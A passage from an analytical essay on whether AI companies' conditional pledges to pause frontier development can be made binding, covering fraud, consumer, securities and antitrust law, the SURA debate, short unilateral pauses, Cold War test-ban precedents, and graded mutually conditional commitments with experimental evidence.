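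These rules rarely apply to a public pledge, because nobody has given the company anything in return for it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration when somebody has reasonably relied on it. A rival might try that argument if it had stopped training because it believed the pledge, but if the pledge was conditional on every developer stopping, that condition would still be unmet. A government or a rival that wanted these protections would need to get the pledge written into a contract.

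### Promising without intending to perform

Fraud law is better suited to insincerity because it concerns what the speaker had in mind when making the promise. *Insincere Promises* (2005), by Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass, is the main work on the subject. It explains that a promise normally also tells the listener that the speaker intends to keep it. A speaker who has no such intention is lying, and a victim who relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result may be able to sue. Victims can sometimes recover punitive damages, which they usually can't get for an ordinary broken contract. Context can change what a promise conveys, so a chief executive's "I think so" on a conference stage probably tells a listener less about his company's plans than a signed policy would.

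An insincere pledge could in theory be a lie even if its condition is never met, because the lie is complete as soon as the signer makes the promise. Proving the lie is much harder. Even a broken promise doesn't prove that the signer never meant to keep it, because people change their minds. If the condition is never met, the accuser doesn't have even a broken promise, and must show what the signer would have done in circumstances that never arose.

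An executive's email saying "China will never agree to this" wouldn't prove insincerity, because sincere signers can also expect their conditions to go unmet. The accuser would need something more like "and if they do, we'll find a way out."

Such documents occasionally turn up. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), Wharf, a Hong Kong company, had sold an American firm an option to buy a share of its cable television business while secretly intending never to honour it. Internal papers suggested this intent, and a jury awarded the American firm $67 million in compensation and $58.5 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that selling an option with such a secret intent violated securities law. But Wharf had refused to honour the option when the buyer tried to use it, and the buyer had done work in exchange for it. Someone who merely admired an AI company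 for its pledge has no comparable loss.

An employee who relied on an insincere pledge might be able to sue for fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim by a man who had moved from New York to Los Angeles after his new employer made false promises about his job. An engineer who turned down a better-paid offer because a lab had promised to pause could make a similar argument, if the promise was specific and evidence emerged that the lab had never meant it.

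### Customers and shareholders

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive, but it must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies.

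The FTC could probably apply the same approach to an AI company that falsely told customers it was already giving evaluators access or delaying its models. A promise about what the company would do after a worldwide agreement is much harder to call misleading while none exists. An executive who says he would support a pause is also expressing a political opinion, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

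That protection has limits when a company talks about its own conduct. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let a lawsuit go ahead over Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, ruling that the statements were commercial speech even though they contributed to a public debate. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Nike's statements were about present conditions, which a court can check.

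Huamani and Chan reported that Anthropic was heading for a public share offering in September, so securities law is relevant too. A company may not lie to investors about something important to them, including its intentions. Listed companies have extra protection for statements about their future plans, particularly if they warn investors about what could go wrong, but this protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

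Investors suing over a fraudulent statement normally also have to show that it cost them money. If Anthropic's pledge to support a pause turned out to be insincere, shareholders would learn that the company was less likely to stop selling its products, and the share price might well rise. An investor who had sold for fear of a pause could complain of having sold too cheaply. Most other investors would have more reason to complain if the company kept the pledge without having warned them that it might.

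### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first lawsuit over the September statements came from customers who feared that the statements were sincere. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down together, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

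The plaintiffs say the coordination took place mostly on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei, but that it began to take shape with the July staff letter. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A pledge of the form "we will if they will" is therefore much closer to their complaint than Anthropic's decision to delay its next model.

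Their main difficulty is showing an agreement. American courts require more than evidence that competitors said or did similar things at about the same time. Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay only in general terms. The law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation, which was part of what Amodei proposed.

If the plaintiffs can show an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could argue that their case differs because of the scale of the danger, or because common safety standards are different from a ban on bidding, but that would be a considerable risk.

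A company can get into legal trouble for offering to compete less, even if its rivals ignore the offer. On a call with investors in 2004, the head of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, said the company would stop fighting for its only rival's customers and raise its prices, as long as the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting the rival to collude, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. A pledge meant to prevent a catastrophe has a much more respectable aim than raising coupon prices, but it is also a public offer to compete less if a competitor does the same.

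Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations between labs. At a Senate hearing, Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Without one, even a sincere executive has a legal reason to keep a pledge vague and avoid discussing it with competitors.

The legal risk is also greatest for the companies that do the most to slow down. A lab that praised Amodei's essay and changed nothing has given the plaintiffs very little evidence. Two labs that agreed on a three-month delay and kept to it would give them a much stronger case, even though many safety advocates want that kind of agreement.

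## Would it be better to stop first and invite rivals to follow?

A company that doubts its rivals will ever agree to stop could stop anyway and ask them to join it. In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about this idea under the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which Scott Alexander coined to attack the idea. The most practical proposal was a limited pause that would end if nobody followed.

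### The SURA debate

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) most favors a global pause, preferably lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is his fallback if the world can't agree on a pause. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment (making AI do what people intend) seriously would keep racing until superintelligence was close. They would then pause together, use their joint lead over less careful companies for safety research, and release their model just before those companies caught up.

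Alexander wants these companies to save their lead for the end because they could then use very advanced AI to help with safety research. A company that stops today uses up part of its lead while its models are less useful for that work.

Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others, such as China, to race on. Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues, and that its supporters would give up Plan C even if doing so raised the chance of a global pause only slightly or not at all.

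Plan C also relies on a conditional pledge. The companies race now, and each agrees to pause later if the others do. They would have to keep that pledge when superintelligence is close, which is when a company has the most to gain by breaking it. Until then, a company racing under Plan C looks the same as one racing without it.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) starts from the view that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome and that the world should also prepare a fallback in case it doesn't get one, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that asking companies to stop damages the fallback much. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could harm it and reasonable ones would probably help, though he admits the direction of the effect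 is unclear.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did. Plan C fails this test because every company and country that thinks it is the responsible one can use the same reasoning to speed up. Buterin considers the plan functionally the same as an openly nationalist race. That goes a little too far, since Plan C ends with a pause and a nationalist race doesn't, but the description is fair if the pause never happens.

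Alexander replied that he had repeatedly named a mutual pause as his first choice and a pause among the careful companies as his second. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange the second, but argued that if bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

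*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, some Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side's victory would be safe. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger Ukrainians, but a careful lab could still lose control of its own superintelligence. If that is nearly as likely as a careless lab losing control, it matters little which lab wins.

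The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's plan will probably end in catastrophe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model for research to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. Even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, and nothing happened during each wait, the waits would delay that loss by only 84 days.

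Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay the disaster. This principle is persuasive when stopping does delay it. But if a rival is a few weeks behind and carries on, one lab's stop may delay the disaster by only those few weeks.

### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading lab announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs. It could also stop smaller-scale research aimed at making models more capable. Staff would move to alignment and products, so the lab could avoid layoffs and keep selling its existing models. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the lab would resume training.

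The lab would define the pause itself, in terms of its existing teams and projects. Negotiating a definition that suits OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies could take a long time, while a lab can tell its own teams right away which projects to stop. The lab would say from the start that it wanted to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their work.

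Irving argues that it is not always easier to persuade a company to promise a pause if its rivals pause than to persuade it to pause outright. A company that makes the conditional promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and on reasoning about how they will respond. He argues that companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence.

Suppose Anthropic has promised to pause if OpenAI does, and OpenAI announces that it has stopped training larger models. But OpenAI is still improving its current model with reinforcement learning, and is rumoured to have a secret project. Anthropic's leaders would have to decide whether OpenAI had paused while investors and engineers pressed them for opposite answers. A lab that stops unconditionally avoids this problem because it needs to know only what it is doing itself.

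A limited pause doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the lab must still decide whether its rivals have followed before it resumes training. But by then it has already held back for a while and given them something definite to respond to. Under a conditional pledge, a signer that is unsure what its rivals are doing has a reason never to pause.

Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a continuing race also doesn't apply to Irving's pause, since the plan is to resume. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) recommends something similar on a larger scale. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened,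 development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

### Six weeks of a six-month lead

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is a post on the forum LessWrong that contains Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's training delay. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley gave rough numbers for the case against stopping alone. He supposed that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful lab builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent if anyone else does. On those numbers, a careful lab that drops out makes the world more dangerous unless its example changes what the others do.

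We can extend these numbers to a lab with a six-month lead. If it stops for six weeks and its rivals keep going at the same speed, the lead shrinks from 26 weeks to 20. Suppose this cuts the lab's chance of getting there first from 80 to 75 percent. Suppose also that if the rivals follow, the six-week stop becomes a long joint pause that raises the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent. All these figures are invented.

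| What the lab does | Chance of a good outcome if nobody follows | If rivals follow | How likely rivals must be to follow for the stop to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 76% | – | – |
| Stops for six weeks, then resumes | 75% | 90% | About 7% |
| Stops for good | 60% | 90% | About 53% |

If rivals don't follow, a limited pause lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, while a permanent stop lowers it by 16. Someone who thinks rivals have a one-in-ten chance of following should therefore support the pause and oppose the permanent stop.

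A small lead makes the pause riskier. If the lab were only eight weeks ahead, a six-week pause would use up most of its lead. If that lowered its chance of finishing first from 60 to 40 percent, it would need about an 18 percent chance that rivals would follow to justify the pause. Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week pause is less risky against China than against OpenAI.

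The answer also depends on how much safer the careful lab is than its rivals. If the chance of a good outcome were 60 percent whoever won, a failed pause would not reduce safety, and even a slight chance that rivals would follow would justify pausing. Much of the disagreement between Häggström and Alexander comes from how large they take this safety advantage to be. Outsiders have no good way to measure it, and every lab has a motive to overestimate its own.

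Rivals would also try to work out whether the pause was real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. An insincere lab loses nothing by pausing during a gap in its schedule. Suppose a rival initially thinks the leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that half of sincere leaders would announce a six-week pause. If one in ten insincere leaders would use a gap in their schedules this way, the announcement raises the rival's confidence that the leader is sincere to 83 percent, but if four in ten would, it rises only to 56 percent. Outside evaluators could help by checking when the lab had planned to start the run and what its chips were doing during the pause.

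A costly pause may still delay dangerous AI very little. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, holding back one pretraining run for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the later run starts from a better position. In the same model, keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

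So a lab that wants its pause to gain time as well as trust should stop the research too, which is the stronger of the two versions Irving describes. Stopping it would also make the pause harder to fake, because hundreds of researchers would know that their projects had stopped.

Even a genuine and visible pause fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival uses the six weeks to catch up. The pause can also fail because it is too short. A rival company's board might respond within six weeks, but the Chinese government would probably need longer just to decide whether the offer was serious. A longer pause gives it more time to answer but uses up more of the leader's advantage.

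### Osgood's small steps

During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a middle course between an arms race and unilateral disarmament. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he suggested that one side take a series of small conciliatory steps. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule whether or not the other side had promised anything, and invite a response without dictating what it should be. The steps had to be easy to check and small enough to leave the country able to defend itself. If the other side reciprocated, the next step could be larger. If it took advantage, the first side would resist firmly and then go back to offering small steps.

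Osgood thought that mistrust kept governments from negotiating, and that they could reduce it by acting before they had an agreement. He wanted them to continue for some time even without a response, since a suspicious opponent would probably dismiss the first step as a trick. A lab that paused once for six weeks and then resumed would give up earlier than he advised.

John F. Kennedy tried something close to this on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Soviet press printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America's broadcasts. Ten days after the speech, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

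The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment", but it wasn't a clean experiment. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months earlier. The halt also required little of the Americans at first, because they had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962. A Soviet official could have asked, as StanislavKrym's commenter did, whether this was a concession or a gap in the schedule.

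Kennedy's halt was conditional, but it began without requiring any promise from the Soviet Union, which could end it only by testing where everyone would notice. The treaty's three signers also didn't wait for every nuclear power to agree. France and China refused to join and later tested in the atmosphere for years, yet the three signers kept to the treaty.

Other halts in nuclear testing went worse. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing without a treaty, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the Americans to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. This is how Irving's plan would look if nobody followed. Still, the halt led Moscow to let American scientists set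 up earthquake sensors near its main test site in 1986, which showed that it would accept monitoring on its own soil.

An AI lab has a harder decision than Kennedy did. The United States already had a large arsenal and couldn't lose it by missing a few months of tests, whereas a lab's lead may be only a few months long. Atmospheric tests were also easy to detect, but a training run happens inside a data centre, and a rival can describe it as something else.

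### Lost leads, careless rivals and nervous investors

Amodei argues for staying in front partly because it gives a company influence. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, though he concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for others.

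The same argument supports pausing first, because competitors could copy a pause too. But they would lose far more by copying a pause than by copying a safety test. A company that stopped for six weeks from a comfortable lead would keep most of its influence, while one that fell to third place might have none. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and large parts of its lead several times and still considers the strategy a success. That makes it harder to argue that another six weeks would ruin the company.

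In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that companies can take precautions such as extra monitoring or delays only if they have a lead and some market power. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a start-up that builds tools for training AI, sponsored the post, although Decker says this didn't affect his views.

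His argument is strong against an open-ended stop by the most careful lab, but weaker against a six-week pause by a lab that is six months ahead, because that lab would still have 20 weeks in which to be careful. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right, a lab would do better to save its lead for later, as Alexander advises. But a lab that waits may not recognise the right moment to stop, or may no longer be willing to stop when it comes. A short pause now would at least give it practice in stopping.

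Investors might not wait for the pause to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably mean a long slump. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace says she thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. Grace's argument is convincing about society as a whole but less reassuring for a single company, because the industry could recover quickly from a pause that had bankrupted the lab that began it.

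Investors did not seem to panic when Anthropic announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else or may have judged that the measures would hardly affect the business. A halt to all research with no fixed end would test their confidence much more severely.

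Staff could also leave and take their knowledge to competitors. Moving people to alignment and products, as Irving suggests, would keep many of them busy, but some researchers want to build the most capable models and would leave for a company where they could. Others might join because of the pause. Amodei says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. Nobody knows which group would be larger, since no frontier developer has yet stopped all its capability research to see whether others would follow.

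A lab that invites its rivals to follow also takes on some of the antitrust risk that Valassis took when it offered to compete less. The lab's lawyers would probably prefer to announce the pause without the invitation.

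## How can a conditional pledge be written so that it constrains the signer?

If a developer pledges that "We would pause if everyone else did", any other developer can release it from the pledge by refusing to pause. The wording also leaves the signer to decide what a pause is, how long it lasts and whether the others have really paused. Careful drafting can fix most of these faults, but it can't make a hopeless condition achievable, so a good pledge also has to require something of the signer while the condition is unmet.

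### Redrafting the sentence

A frontier developer that meant the promise could publish something like this:

> For 90 days, we will stop all training runs on more than 1,000 chips and all research meant to make our models more capable. The 90 days will begin two weeks after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed this pledge. The auditor named below will decide whether each signer has stopped, using records of what its chips are doing. If the auditor finds that another signer has not stopped, we may resume. If the three have not signed by 1 June 2027, we will publish what we did to persuade them and what we will do instead.

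A pledge constrains its signer more if it uses "will stop" instead of "would pause", which describes a state of mind. "Would support a pause" is weaker still, because a company can support a pause by issuing a statement.

The redraft also specifies what the company will do and for how long. Otherwise, a "pause" could mean postponing a release while training continues, or stopping for a weekend. A fixed duration helps sincere companies too, since a board that would never accept an open-ended stop might accept a three-month one.

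The redraft replaces "everyone" with three named rivals. If each has an independent, even chance of signing, the chance that all three sign is 12.5 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for ten rivals. Suppose again that an insincere signer gains goodwill worth 1 and would lose 20 by breaking its word. It would sign the version with ten rivals, where its expected loss is 0.02, but not the version with three, where its expected loss is 2.5. A signer can still make the condition impossible to meet by naming a company that it knows will refuse. The redraft leaves out Chinese developers for that reason, and a signer that worries about them could add a second clause offering a longer stop if they join.

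The least obvious change is to make the pledge depend on rivals signing it rather than on their stopping. Labs that each promise to stop once the others have stopped can wait for one another forever. If each promises to stop once the others have signed the same text, nobody has to go first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint unconditional one, and that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma while an unconditional one can't. In such a game, a company that simply stops gives its rival an incentive to race. A company that has signed a binding mutual pledge can only choose between everyone stopping and everyone racing, and it prefers that everyone stop. If it can sign and still race, it faces the original dilemma again.

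The auditor takes the decision away from the signer. Australia's climate pledge shows that an outside judge isn't enough, because the government could ignore the Climate Change Authority's findings. In the redraft, the 90 days begin automatically once the last rival signs, and a signer can resume early only if the auditor finds that another signer has cheated. The signers would have to choose the auditor beforehand, and no single company should be able to dismiss it.

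The review date limits how long a company can collect credit for the same promise, and it gives outsiders a deadline to check.

Even the redrafted pledge may cost an insincere company very little, if its leaders have good reason to think that Google DeepMind won't sign.

### Fourteen days plus 0.8 of the other's wait

A graded pledge replaces the single condition with a schedule, so that the signer does more as its rivals do more. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a natural starting point. Suppose two labs each promise to wait 14 days plus 0.8 of the other's wait. If both keep their word, they wait the same number of days, *w*, and

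*w* = 14 + 0.8*w*,

so *w* = 14 / (1 − 0.8) = 70 days. That is five times what either lab promised to do alone, and it falls within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If one lab refuses to wait at all, the other waits 14 days.

Without the 14 unconditional days, each lab would promise only 0.8 of the other's wait, and the only waits that would satisfy both promises are zero days each. Fischbacher and colleagues expected cooperation among their Zurich students to keep falling for a similar reason. Each day that both labs add to the unconditional part lengthens both waits by five days.

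The share of the other lab's wait that each lab adds to its own has to be below one, or the pledge needs a maximum. If each lab promised to wait 14 days plus the whole of the other's wait, no finite wait would satisfy both promises.

A schedule also makes it easier to see how willing each lab is when executives at both say they "would support a pause." A lab that offers to match 0.8 of its rival's wait is plainly more willing than one that offers to match 0.1. If these two labs are rivals, the first waits 27 days and the second 17.

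With more than two labs, the pledge has to specify whose wait counts. Each lab could base its wait on the average of the others' waits or on the shortest one. The sum doesn't work, because with four rivals it grows faster than any lab could match. For a group of five labs, the table shows how long the willing ones wait when some refuse to wait at all. The second column gives, for comparison, the results of an all-or-nothing promise to wait 70 days if every other lab does.

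| Labs that refuse | All-or-nothing | 14 days + 0.8 of the shortest wait | 14 days + 0.8 of the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | 70 days | 70 days |
| One | 0 | 14 | 35 |
| Two | 0 | 14 | 23 |
| Three | 0 | 14 | 17.5 |

The average rule works best when a lab refuses to join, but it lets that lab carry on while the others wait 35 days. The shortest-wait rule gives the last lab a stronger reason to join, because joining adds 56 days to everyone else's wait, compared with 35 under the average rule. A group that expects one lab never to join should probably use the average rule.

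A lab that cheats does more damage than one that openly refuses. Suppose two labs announce waits of 70 days, but one secretly starts using its new model after 14. If the honest lab had known, its promise would have required a wait of only 14 + 0.8 × 14, or about 25 days, so the deception makes it wait about 45 days longer.

The remedy is to count only the days of waiting that an outside evaluator has confirmed. If both labs start on the same date, each can compare its own wait with the other's throughout. If one quits on day 30, the other owes 38 days in total, so it stops waiting eight days later. An evaluator who took a week to notice the cheating would still report it before then.

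Labs rarely finish their models on the same day, though. If they take turns, and each sets its wait based on the other's last confirmed wait, the waits go 14, 25, 34, 41 and so on, and the ninth is the first longer than 60 days. If each lab finishes three models a year, reaching the ninth wait takes about a year and a half. Labs that expect AI to start improving itself sooner than that should begin with a longer unconditional wait.

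### "I will if you will"

Economists worked out the theory of such pledges mainly for climate talks. The 2015 essay "Price Carbon—I Will If You Will", reprinted in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea with a game. Ten selfish players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each dollar a player puts in returns only 20 cents to that player. If the referee just makes everyone pay what they pledged, each player does best by pledging nothing.

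The referee then changes one rule so that everyone pays only as much as the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 now can't lose money. If somebody else pledges nothing, the player keeps the $10, and if everybody pledges $10, each ends up with $20. The new rule makes pledging everything the selfish choice, without making the players less greedy or the referee stricter.

The essay compares individual climate targets to a road where drivers set their own speed limits. Enforcing those limits would achieve nothing, because everybody would choose the speed they already wanted to drive. People accept a common limit lower than most would choose for themselves because it slows others down too.

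Parties to a common commitment need a common unit for measuring it. Before the Kyoto treaty, negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for sharing out emissions cuts and agreed on none, which is one reason Cramton and colleagues prefer a minimum carbon price. A waiting period measured in days has a similar advantage for AI labs, because no lab can dispute the length of a day. It isn't perfectly fair, since a lab gives up more by waiting if its new model is a big improvement on its last one.

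The lowest-pledge rule also has a serious weakness, because a single signer can reduce everyone's commitment to zero by pledging zero. In the game, nobody wants to do this, since all ten players gain from full cooperation. But an AI lab that expects to win the race might. For carbon prices, the essay proposes setting the level by a supermajority vote, which would produce a coalition of the willing.

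Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked out a more flexible version. Each party publishes a conditional commitment function, a schedule of the most it agrees to do for every combination of things the others might do. This maximum may never fall when the others do more. The parties must then carry out the largest set of actions that fits every schedule, meaning that *a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(what the others do) for every party *i*, where *a*ᵢ is what party *i* does and *c*ᵢ is its schedule. The two labs' promise is a function of this kind. Any common wait up to 70 days fits both schedules, so both labs must wait 70 days.

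Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, suggest that countries could write conditional pledges into their own laws. In their example, country A offers to cut one billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion that the world cuts, up to ten billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight billion if the world cuts at least 30 billion. Together the offers come to 34 billion, so all four laws take effect at once without anyone having to negotiate a treaty.

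The example also shows that all-or-nothing thresholds are fragile. If D drops out, the other three can offer only 26 billion, which is below the 30 billion threshold. B and C then owe nothing, and A owes nothing either because it has nothing to match. Partly for this reason, Heitzig and colleagues recommend smooth schedules, under which the others' obligations shrink a little instead of vanishing when one country has a recession and lowers its offer.

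The parties don't all have to offer the same thing. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025), Heitzig's fullest account of the theory, applies it to the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where six governments made 22 demands of one another before they reached a deal. Eight commitments would have been enough for the same result. For instance, the United States would reduce its oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth, and Germany would stimulate growth if Britain cut tariffs. Likewise, an AI lab could offer to wait longer if a rival admits evaluators.

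Under Heitzig's main theorem, an outcome is efficient if no group of parties could improve on it by changing their schedules together. Efficient means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But if parties can change their schedules only one at a time, many poor outcomes are stable too, including the one in which everybody offers nothing. So the parties need to talk, or have time to adjust, to reach an efficient outcome. The theory also assumes that the commitments bind.

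### Conditional pledges in the laboratory

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a simple version on 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player had 10 points and could either keep them or put them all into a common project. Each contribution gave every member 6 points, so the contributor lost 4 points while the group as a whole gained 20.

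In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player named a condition, from "contribute in any case" through "only if at least three others do" to "in no case". A computer then found the largest group of contributors consistent with everyone's conditions and made its members contribute. For example, if three players each required two other contributors, one required all four others and one refused, the first three contributed.

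In the last ten rounds, 93 percent of players contributed under the conditional rule, compared with 60 percent under the ordinary one. In a second version, each player had a 20 percent chance of being someone who gained nothing from the project, and nobody knew who those players were. Among the players who stood to gain, the rates were 81 and 53 percent. The two rules produced similar results at first, but contributions then fell under the ordinary rule and held up under the conditional one.

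The conditional rule worked even when some players refused to contribute, because the others could ask for two or three partners instead of all four. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, emphasise that the rule lets players offer more without risk. If three people in a group already contribute, another player can offer to join "if all four others do", and pays only if they do.

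In the version with hidden refusers, cooperation broke down at the very end, when some players tried to free-ride on the others and whole groups stopped contributing. This result is less encouraging for AI, because a lab that believes it is one model away from superintelligence may also think it is in the last round.

Graded pledges have also done fairly well. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) let players offer a chosen amount if the group's total reached a chosen level. When players knew one another's payoffs, almost 80 percent of the outcomes were efficient. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, which he calls very preliminary, Oechssler (2026) proposes that each party make two offers at once. The first protects what the group has already achieved and the second suggests something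 better, so proposing an improvement doesn't put the existing deal at risk. He also reports that conditional contributions have worked in groups of up to 15. A fundraiser for Ukraine raised more than €60,000 with a related rule, under which people promised to give a number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much.

In the laboratory experiments, a computer carried out the pledges and no player could back out. The results are therefore good evidence that people will make useful conditional offers when they can rely on enforcement, but the experiments did not test whether a company would keep such a promise without it.

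### What the signer owes while it waits

Four of the five duties below cost the signer time, money or freedom of action even if no rival ever signs. The fifth costs little, but it makes the pledge harder to forget. A company could add them to the redrafted pledge almost word for word:

- Within 30 days, we will send this text to each named rival, and ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge the arrangement.
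- We will not lobby against any law or agreement that would help to bring the pause about, or pay anyone else to do so.
- We will spend $20 million a year on ways for outsiders to check a pause, and give the results to everyone.
- Every six months, we will publish whom we have approached, what they answered, and what we spent.
- If the pledge has not taken effect by the review date, we will make the same offer to a smaller group, wait 30 days on our own after our next model, or withdraw the pledge publicly.

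With these terms, the signer accepts the tests of sincerity that outsiders already apply. The first term specifies two actions because a promise to "work towards" an agreement would constrain the signer almost as little as the original sentence.

The ban on lobbying is the hardest clause to draft. Contract law sometimes penalises a party that prevents the condition on its own promise from being met, but a public pledge needs to spell out what counts as doing so. A signer that supports export controls on chips, as Amodei does, should list them as an exception from the start and say what China would have to do for the signer to support relaxing them. The ban should also cover large political donations by senior executives, because a rule that covered only company money would have missed Greg Brockman's donation to Leading the Future.

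An insincere frontier developer might well pay twenty million dollars for the publicity, since the sum is small for such a company. The money would still make the condition easier to meet. If the research produced a reliable way to check what a data centre was training, the company would also lose its best excuse for refusing a deal.

The last duty prevents the signer from leaving the offer open for years, as the EU did with its offer to cut emissions by 30 percent. One of the three choices is to pause briefly without waiting for rivals. The other two are easier, but withdrawing publicly would at least stop the signer from getting credit for the pledge.

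### A law that waits for other laws

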